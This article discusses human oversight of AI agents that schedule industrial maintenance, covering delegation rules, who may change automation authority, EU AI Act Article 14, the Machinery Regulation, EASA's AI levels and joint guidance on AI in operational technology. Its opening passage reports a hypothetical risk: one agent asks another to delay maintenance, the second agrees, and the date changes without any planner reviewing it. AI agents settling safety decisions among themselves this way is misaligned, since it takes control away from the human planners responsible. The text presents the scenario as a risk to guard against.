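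Another risk is that several agents will settle a maintenance date among themselves. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of such systems, gives an example in which a maintenance agent reports a machine as unavailable and a manufacturing agent then revises its schedule. The manufacturing agent could also request that the maintenance be delayed until an order is finished. If the maintenance agent accepts, the date changes without a planner considering it. Di Maggio recommends setting rules for which agents may delegate to which others and recording each handover. The limit on postponing should also apply to the machine, so that it holds whichever agent makes the request.

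Someone must also decide when the limits change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* describes systems in which the person can switch automation on or off, the computer can, or each can suggest a switch for the other to approve. Di Maggio suggests that an agent should drop back to observing when its data no longer resemble the data it was built for. In maintenance, it would be safest to let the scheduler do that by itself but require a person to restore its authority.

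Each proposal should also state its uncertainty, its assumptions and the alternatives, and Di Maggio would have the software block any that don't. This rule is useful for important decisions, but for 200 routine ones it would produce a lot of text that nobody reads. A company could therefore require the full version only for postponements and large purchases.

### What do the rules require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, requires makers to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Firms that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A firm that gives its planner 36 seconds per decision would struggle to show that its oversight complies.

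Most maintenance schedulers are probably not high-risk under the Act. A system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU law, or if its use is on a separate list. That list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so a model that helps protect a gas network from dangerous pressure might qualify, while one that proposes when to clean a factory's fans is unlikely to. The list also covers systems that monitor workers' performance or assign tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. A scheduler could therefore be high-risk because of how it chooses the technician, even if its choice of date raises no legal issue.

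As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to safety components of products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Buyers can find the current dates in the latest consolidated text, since many published guides still give the original ones.

Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships, says in *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* that the Act mentions the maritime industry in only a few places and leaves considerable gaps. Bureau Veritas' own guidelines, NI 692, stress human oversight. They call for crews to have enough training to know what a system can and can't do, and to recognise bias in its output.

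The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour can evolve. This rule would cover a model that stops a press when it detects a hand, but normally not one that only suggests when to service the press. Connecting the second model to the stop switch could bring it under the rule.

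The European aviation regulator, EASA, has grouped AI systems into three levels in its guidance. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 is human-AI teaming, and level 3 is advanced automation. Within level 2, EASA separates cooperation, where the system carries out tasks under a person's direction, from collaboration, where the two work towards a shared goal and can adjust the plan together. A system that issues maintenance alerts or proposals would be at level 1, so most of the systems that researchers study as human-autonomy teams in maintenance do not yet meet EASA's definition of teaming.

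Government advice on industrial control systems is stricter about language models. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety, to plan for the AI failing, and not to rely on language models for safety decisions. Under this advice, an agent on the ship could draft the work order for a safety valve test but should not decide to postpone the test.
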